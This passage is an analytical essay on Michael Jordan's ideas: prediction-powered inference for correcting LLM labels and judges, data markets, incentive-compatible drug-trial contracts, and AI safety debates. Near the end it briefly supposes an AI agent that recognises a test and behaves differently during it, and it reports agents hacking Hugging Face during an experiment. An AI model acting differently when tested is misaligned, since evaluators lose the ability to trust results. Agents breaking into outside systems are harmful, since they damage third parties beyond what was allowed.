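*PPI++* says in its abstract that its intervals "always" improve on those from labels alone, but more carefully in the body that they are "essentially never worse". *No Free Lunch* (2025) disputes the "always" because, even with unlimited predictions, the method depends on a labelled sample that may be very small. The researcher has to estimate λ from that same sample. For normally distributed data and unlimited predictions, a standard calculation shows that tuning λ reduces the variance only if the squared correlation between prediction and truth is greater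 than 1/(n − 2). The correlation therefore has to be above about 0.05 with 400 labels and about 0.32 with 12.

Small samples cause a different problem when the model is very accurate. Suppose a model is wrong in one case out of 100, always in the same direction, and a researcher checks 50 cases. She has a 60% chance of finding no errors. If she finds none, the usual formula gives the same result as if the model were perfect. With a million predictions, that is an interval of about ± 0.001 around a value that is off by 0.01. The proofs of coverage for *PPI++* hold in the limit of many labels, so the sample must be large enough to include some of the model's mistakes.

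The basic idea is older than PPI. *PPI++* relates it to methods for missing data and to survey sampling, where statisticians have long used auxiliary data to make their estimates more precise. Jordan's group showed how to do this using someone else's model as a black box, for medians and regression coefficients as well as means.

### Language models as annotators and judges

Social scientists increasingly use LLMs to turn text into data, as in the newspaper example. In *Large Language Models*, a framework for economists first posted in December 2024, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) arrived at much the same remedy as Jordan. They call it an old idea in econometrics. The researcher first decides how she would measure something with unlimited time and money, usually by having an expert read every document. She does this for a small validation sample and uses the results to correct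 the LLM's labels for the rest.

They also found that, without a validation sample, changing the model or the wording of the prompt changed the size, statistical significance and even the sign of the estimated effects in applications to finance and politics. They argue that benchmark scores don't solve this, because people expect an LLM that does well on one task to do well on similar ones, as a person would, and LLMs often don't.

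High overall accuracy does not guarantee an accurate comparison between groups. Suppose an LLM that sorts bills in the US Congress by topic overstates the share of health bills by five points among Democrats' bills and understates it by five points among Republicans'. If each party introduces half of the bills, the LLM gets the overall share exactly right but the gap between the parties wrong by ten points. Jordan's point about AlphaFold applies here too, since a model can be unbiased overall and badly biased on the specific question someone asks.

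Ludwig and colleagues found that combining corrected LLM labels with the validation sample often gave more precise results than using the validation sample alone. They extend the argument to simulated survey respondents. A pollster could ask an LLM to answer as thousands of different voters would, but would still need a small sample of real voters to correct the answers. Other researchers have applied similar corrections to verbal autopsies, in which relatives describe how someone died and a model infers the cause. *A Moment-Based Generalization to Post-Prediction Inference* (2025) cites that work and a method for LLM annotations in social science.

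AI developers have the same problem when they test their systems. Grading thousands of chatbot answers by hand is slow, so they often use a second LLM as the judge. PPI applies directly, with the judge's grade as f, a human expert's grade as y, and the chatbot's average grade as the quantity to estimate. Suppose the judge gives chatbot A 80% and chatbot B 76%, but human checks show that it overrates A by seven points and B by one. The corrected scores are 73% and 75%, which reverses the order. With a few hundred human checks for each chatbot, the difference between them would still be uncertain by several points, so the developer couldn't say which is better. Each new chatbot would also need new human grades, since a judge that graded the old one accurately may overrate the next because of its style.

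Statisticians are still working on PPI. *Beyond Point Predictions* (September 2026) proposes a version that uses information about a whole distribution of possible outcomes instead of a single guess. It also cites a 2025 conference paper on automatic evaluation with few human labels.

### Where the labels come from

The correction works only if the labelled cases represent the population being studied. If a researcher labels 400 front-page articles and the LLM labels the whole newspaper, she learns only how the LLM errs on front pages. She can label more of some kinds of article than others, provided she knows the probability of picking each article and weights the LLM's error on it by the inverse of that probability.

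Angelopoulos and colleagues extended PPI to two situations in which the labelled and unlabelled data differ. In one, the mix of cases changes but the relation between features and outcomes does not, and reweighting the data corrects for the difference. In the other, the proportions of the outcomes change. For example, they used labelled images from an underwater camera in 2013 to count the plankton in images from 2014, when plankton made up a different share of the organic matter photographed. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of plankton, mistakes 10% of everything else for plankton, and reports 42% plankton in the new year. The true share is then 40%, because 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.42. The calculation assumes that plankton and other matter each look the same in both years. The researchers say that more general changes, in which several things shift at once, remain an open problem.

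So PPI alone does not solve Jordan's problem of the ten-year-old surgical data, because labels from that time would correct a model's predictions towards the survival rates of that time. A hospital would need some recent outcomes, or a good reason to think that only the mix of patients had changed.

The validity of PPI also depends on the model not having learned from the labels that the researcher uses to correct it, according to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026). A model that has memorized the labelled cases makes fewer mistakes on them than on other cases, so the correction is too small. This is hard to rule out for commercial LLMs because their developers rarely disclose the training data, and Ludwig and colleagues found signs that LLMs had trained on common economic datasets. Researchers can avoid the problem by collecting labels after the model's release. Some scientists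 have no ready-made model and must train one on their own few labels. For them, Zrnic and Candès's *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) offers a version of PPI that rotates which labels are used for training, so that each label checks a model that was not trained on it. This gives more precise results than setting aside some of the labels for training.

Jordan recommends PPI above all for questions at the edge of knowledge, where he expects foundation models to be most biased. But PPI may save the least work on these questions, because it saves the most labels where the model is already fairly good. If the predictions are only weakly related to the truth, λ falls towards zero and the scientist has to rely on her own measurements, which may be expensive for the same reasons that the training data were scarce. PPI would still protect her from publishing a narrow interval around a wrong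 number.

### One answer at a time

PPI also doesn't show whether a chatbot's user should believe a particular answer. In the newspaper example, the researcher learns that between 48% and 56% of articles are pessimistic, but not whether the LLM classified any one article correctly. Angelopoulos and colleagues contrast PPI with conformal prediction, which does give a range for an individual case, and note that neither method can do what the other does. A patient who asks an LLM about her operation wants to know about her own case, not an average. PPI makes LLMs much more useful for research, but it doesn't supply the error bars that Jordan finds missing from conversations with them.

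In the 2025 paper, Jordan gives the method a second, strategic purpose. A company that supplies data or a model may deliberately bias it to suit its own goals. Jordan argues that the company has less reason to do this, and more reason to improve its coverage of what customers need, if it knows they will check its output against their own measurements. He offers no formal model or data to support this. The deterrent seems credible when a large customer can take its business elsewhere, and much weaker when one laboratory corrects an LLM that hundreds of millions of people use without checking. Somebody must also have the measurements, and whoever paid to collect them may not want to share them for free.

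## Language models as parts of markets and institutions

Jordan doubts that people will end up consulting a few big LLMs about everything, as they do a search engine, because a laboratory that has paid for its own measurements or a shop with detailed sales records may prefer to keep that data to itself. He told Machine Learning Street Talk that other knowledge goes out of date before anyone can collect it. His example is a walk through Copenhagen, where the goods on sale and what passers-by want change from moment to moment.

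On the High Signal podcast episode *AI at Planetary Scale*, Jordan described how San Francisco gets its food. A seller with too many tomatoes notices that another part of the city has few and drives there. Enough decisions like that keep the restaurants supplied every day, though nobody manages the whole process, and he counts this as a form of intelligence. The economist Friedrich Hayek made much the same argument against central planning in 1945. The argument has become less convincing for knowledge that is merely short-lived, because an LLM with internet access can look up today's tomato prices, but it still holds for knowledge that people choose to withhold.

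Those people need a reason to share what they know, and to do so truthfully. This is why Jordan is interested in mechanism design, which means choosing the rules of an interaction so that self-interested people produce a good result. For example, a parent can let one child cut the cake and the other pick the first slice, without needing to know how hungry or greedy either child is.

### Wikipedia and the personal assistant

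In the 2025 paper, Jordan describes an unwritten bargain behind web search. Writers let search engines use their pages for free, and the search engines sent them readers. LLMs answer questions themselves, so fewer readers reach those pages. On Scaling Theory, he argued that AI summaries have likewise weakened the incentive to write Wikipedia articles. Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, has a related worry, pointing out in Sherwood News' *AI is mining the sum of human knowledge from Wikipedia* that people who follow a link to the site can learn to edit it or donate.

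Worse articles would eventually hurt the AI companies too, but they still might not pay for better ones, because anyone can copy the articles for free and each company does best if a competitor pays.

Jordan is also sceptical about what the companies plan to sell. He calls an AI secretary that whispers advice all day "a dumb business model", because people want to think for themselves and will turn it off. He told Cerf that an assistant for shopping and calendars would annoy many people as much as it helped them, and could not by itself justify the huge sums the companies spend. But the companies also have other products, and he concedes that Anthropic has found something of a market in programming.

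He expects that market to be fragile. He says companies would rather run AI themselves than send money to OpenAI or Anthropic, and that they now can, because anyone can download Chinese open-weight models. He is "almost certain" that customers will move that way, and thinks the two labs could collapse without necessarily bringing down the economy. Early evidence points the other way. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that Anthropic had two profitable quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public. But two quarters are weak evidence about the next five years. Much depends on how many customers need the very best model. A bank may not need it to sort routine letters, but a software company may pay extra for it if its programmers save an hour a day.

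### A market for songs

Jordan's favourite working example is United Masters, a music company. He sits on its board and advised it on the design of its market.

On an ordinary streaming service, listeners pay the platform or hear its advertisements, and musicians get a small share of the revenue. United Masters adds brands, which need music for products and advertising. A machine-learning system suggests a song that suits the brand and its customers, and the brand pays the musician when it uses the song. The company measures how audiences react. Other brands can see these reactions, and those that want a similar audience have a reason to approach the same musician.

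Jordan describes United Masters as an AI system that has created jobs. He says it has signed more than 1.5 million musicians and that its customers include the NBA and Bose. He gives no figures for what the musicians earn, and signing up doesn't mean a musician has a job. If brands bought 10,000 songs a year, fewer than one musician in a hundred could sell one. Jordan also notes that streaming platforms have a strong incentive to replace musicians with generative AI. A brand that needs 30 seconds of cheerful background music has the same incentive. United Masters should be less vulnerable to this where a brand wants the musician's fans as well as the song, since a generated track has no fans.

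### A market for personal data

The second design is a mathematical model from *On Three-Layer Data Markets* (Fallah, Jordan and colleagues, 2024). In the model, a user gives data to platforms in exchange for a service, and the platforms sell the data to a third party, such as an advertiser. The paper's running example of a platform is Mastercard. To keep users, platforms can add random noise to the data before selling it. Users prefer more noise, but buyers pay less for noisier data.

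Each platform first decides whether to enter the market and how much noise to add. The user then chooses which platforms to join, the platforms set prices, and the buyer decides what to buy. The researchers solve the game backwards, starting from the buyer's decision, to find the equilibrium. The user's net benefit is

(number of platforms joined)/2 − α I

where I is how much the buyer learns and α is how much the user minds. With one platform, I = γ²/(2 + σ²), where γ is the correlation between what the platform measures and what the buyer wants to know, and σ² is the variance of the added noise.

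If γ² = 0.5 and α = 4, then without noise I is 0.25 and the user's privacy loss is 1. The service is worth only 0.5, so the user stays away. If the platform adds noise with variance 2, the privacy loss falls to exactly 0.5 and the user is just willing to join. Adding more noise would lower the platform's price, so it has no reason to do so, and the user ends up no better off than without the service.

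Competition between platforms raises the combined benefit to everyone, but the user's share stays at zero. Suppose the buyer values information at 28 per unit. With one platform, the buyer pays 3.5 for information worth 3.5. With two, the information is worth 7, but it overlaps, so each platform can charge only for what its own data add. The buyer pays 3 to each and keeps 1. The user gets two services worth 1 in total and loses 1 in privacy. Fallah and colleagues prove that this pattern holds for any number of platforms, provided the user cares enough about privacy and the buyer's valuation is high enough.

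Regulation can change that. Suppose one platform can live off its service alone, while the other has high costs and must sell data to survive. With the same numbers, and a required noise variance of 8 where the rule sets a minimum, the user's position is:

| Rule | Value of services | Privacy loss | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| No platform may sell data | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
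| Minimum noise for both platforms | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Sales ban for the low-cost platform, minimum noise for the other | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

A complete ban drives the high-cost platform out of the market, so the user loses its service. If both platforms had low costs, a complete ban would be best. The researchers cite a study that provides some evidence for the worry about small firms. It found that the number of new apps fell by half after the EU's privacy law took effect.

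These results are less favorable to markets than Jordan's summaries. In the 2025 paper he leaves the noise level to the platforms because users will shop around for privacy, and on the podcast he said that an effective market wouldn't just wait for the regulator. In the model he helped build, the user gains nothing by shopping around but benefits substantially from a well-chosen rule. The rule requires a regulator who knows the platforms' costs and can check the noise. The model also has only one representative user and one buyer. With many users, a careful person could lose privacy because similar people were careless.

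### Contracts that make bluffing unprofitable

A drug company usually knows more about its drug than the regulator does, and it decides whether to run a trial. In an example from Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, a trial costs $10 million and leads to approval for 80% of effective drugs and, by chance, 5% of ineffective ones. If approval earns $100 million, a company that knows its drug is useless can expect

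0.05 × $100 million − $10 million = −$5 million

and stays away. If approval earns $1 billion, the same company can expect to gain $40 million. Should useless drugs outnumber good ones by 20 to one and all go to trial, 56% of the approved drugs would be useless, although the test is the same. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes the general problem: ordinary testing does nothing to discourage a company that knows it has a placebo.

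Bates and colleagues propose capping the company's profit at the cost of the trial multiplied by an e-value. An e-value is a non-negative number, calculated from the trial results, that averages at most one if the drug doesn't work. A useless drug can therefore earn at most $10 million on average, just enough to pay for the trial. Conversely, if a contract limits a useless drug's average payoff to the cost of its trial, the payoff divided by that cost averages at most one and is therefore an e-value.

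Suppose half of all patients recover without treatment, and a company believes its drug raises this to 60%. The e-value starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for each recovery and by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for each failure. If the drug is useless, the average multiplier is 1 and the company can't expect to gain. With 60 recoveries among 100 patients, the e-value is about 7.5, which allows a profit of $75 million. With 300 among 500, it passes 23,000, and the cap on profit hardly matters.

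The company picks its e-value before the trial. It could choose one that allows revenue of $1 billion if the result is so good that a useless drug would match it only 1% of the time, and nothing otherwise. For a drug that can earn only $100 million, the figure is 10%. The standard of proof thus gets stricter as the potential revenue grows, and the regulator doesn't have to know what that revenue is.

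The researchers also tested simplified versions of US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules, assuming total trial costs of $50 million. If the FDA requires two successful trials, a company testing a placebo loses money on average, even when approval is worth $10 billion. If one success out of two is enough, the same company has an expected profit of $444 million. These figures leave out lawsuits and reputational damage, and assume that the company knows whether its drug works, which it seldom does. The FDA also doesn't cap profits, so a literal version of the contract would probably need a new law.

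Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) bounds the share of approvals that are mistaken, but a regulator who doesn't know the companies' beliefs can draw conclusions only if the companies' choices reveal what they know. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, let the company stop whenever it likes and collect rewards along the way. A useless drug's running e-value has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20 and a 1-in-100 chance of reaching 100. A regulator could therefore promise $100 million for reaching 20 and $500 million for reaching 100, and a company with a useless drug would still collect no more than its $10 million entry cost on average.

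Chugg and colleagues mention a direct application to AI, in contracts that protect customers from a provider that secretly switches them to a worse model. Only the provider knows which model produced an answer.

### Who gets paid for training data

On Machine Learning Street Talk, Jordan complained that AI companies had taken data from the internet and given nothing back to the people who produced it. He was pleased that Anthropic was finally paying people and said that this "has got to be the future".

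Wikimedia already asks heavy commercial users to buy a paid service, Wikimedia Enterprise, and has licensing deals with AI companies. Internet Policy Review's *Mining the commons* treats these deals as evidence of an unequal relationship, in which volunteers supply the raw material and AI platforms keep the profits. A volunteer can't allow public uses of an article while refusing corporate ones. The payments help keep Wikipedia running, which may be what many volunteers want, but they give an individual writer little reason to write.

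Writers who bargain individually would probably earn very little. Suppose the work of ten million writers is worth $1 billion to an AI company, but losing any one writer's work would cost it only a cent. If the company deals with each writer separately, it need offer each no more than a cent, or $100,000 in all. If the writers could refuse together, they could ask for up to $100 each. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, argue for this kind of reason that journalists, researchers and artists need to bargain collectively. A similar effect occurs in Jordan's three-layer model, where overlapping data push prices down.

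Contributors do get something back as users. *How we can understand, and react to, the complicated impacts of AI* describes AI tools as heavily subsidised and notes that they attract people who might never have edited Wikipedia. But their contributions end up in collections that private companies control. Jordan admits that some online services become monopolies quickly, and leaves it to his "economist friends" to decide whether regulation is needed. This leaves a large gap in his case for data markets, because if a few companies buy from millions of people, better matching between them won't raise the price much.

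### Would capable agents make the rules unnecessary?

The podcast's host told Jordan that some people in Silicon Valley think that if you build systems of many capable agents, economic behaviour will emerge on its own. Jordan replied that this is a bad way to do engineering. He later called it naive to think that the data already contain everything about behaviour, but agreed that data can improve on economists' assumption that people are rational.

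The optimists may well be right that an agent that has read about thousands of negotiations will learn to negotiate, but good negotiators can still get a bad result under bad rules. In the three-layer market, more capable platforms would only find the user's breaking point more accurately. Capable AI could also help design better rules, though somebody would still have to decide whom the rules should benefit and then enforce them.

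More capable AI agents could also undermine Jordan's designs. In the drug model, the company chooses whether to run a trial but can't tamper with the outcome. An AI agent that recognised a test and behaved differently during it would break that assumption, and the e-value would then reflect how the agent behaves when tested rather than in ordinary use.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

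When the host mentioned the dangers of unsupervised software, Jordan gave the example of aeroplanes. He said crashes are much rarer than in his childhood, and credited autopilots working with pilots who can step in. The host objected that flying from A to B is a well-specified problem. Jordan agreed that there is more room in the air than on the road, but thought a similar mix of automation and human control could reduce road deaths. He called the idea of putting a superintelligence behind the wheel a "dumb way to think about technology".

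Jordan also uses chemical engineering as a model for AI. In the 2025 paper, he writes that chemical engineers learned to build large plants from modules they understood, which let them find and repair faults and let outsiders take part in regulation. They also had basic physical laws to guide them. AI has no equivalent, and Jordan admits that "we are winging it".

People who fear advanced AI could accept nearly all of this and conclude that developers should slow down until they have such methods. Jordan told Cerf that Yoshua Bengio is "a little different" from Hinton because Bengio takes action on safety. But Bengio also warns of an intelligence explosion. That would weaken the comparison with autopilots, because a pilot can take over only if she notices the problem in time and knows how to fly the plane.

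In summer 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Jordan blamed "bad engineering practices" and said that OpenAI had run stupid experiments in which it let the agents do whatever they wanted. He said chemical engineers would never have allowed explosions just to see how bad they could get. The economist Daron Acemoglu explains the hack differently in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026). He also doubts that superintelligence is the problem, but he suspects that the way labs train their models produces "distorted intelligence". If he is right, more careful experiments would limit the harm but leave its cause in place.

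Bad engineering and dangerous technology can both explain the same incident. The Chernobyl reactor exploded during a badly run safety test, but the poor management of the test didn't mean that reactors were harmless. Engineers use strong walls to contain tests of how things fail. Jordan's criticism of OpenAI's precautions is therefore fair, and it is also a reason to take the agents' abilities seriously.

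### Slowing down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that work on preventing risks needs time to catch up and that commercial competition can make the risks worse. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk reacted favourably. Jordan told Cerf that such calls are "theater". He said the companies know they will carry on, and want to look good while controlling how governments regulate them. He also suspects that they are preparing to excuse missed targets by telling shareholders they were saving humanity.

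A company can sincerely want every lab to slow down and still not slow down itself. Suppose two labs each gain 8 if both slow down and 5 if both race, while a lab that races alone gains 10 and leaves the other with 2. Each lab gains more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and each gets 5. A rule requiring both to slow down would give each of them 8. This is a textbook problem in mechanism design, and it is odd that Jordan doesn't consider it, since he works in that field.

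Karpf's complaint about control is harder to dismiss. He agrees with Amodei about commercial incentives but asks whether the industry should police itself, especially when Amodei's company is winning the race. The November proposal partly answers this. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says safety depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training, plus a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next. Such rules would bind Anthropic too, although they could burden smaller rivals more. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports an unfriendly reception outside the company.

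Jordan sees a role for regulation. He expects data markets to create auditors and insurers, which would give regulators places to intervene, and he wants lawmakers to compare rules by the social welfare they produce. His drug contracts support part of Amodei's case, because they assume a company knows more than its regulator and could earn a fortune from approval. But the contracts work by making a bad product unprofitable, and a company can lose no more than it owns. If an AI system could do damage far exceeding what its developer owns, the threat of lost profits would be too weak, and a government would need the power to stop the project beforehand.
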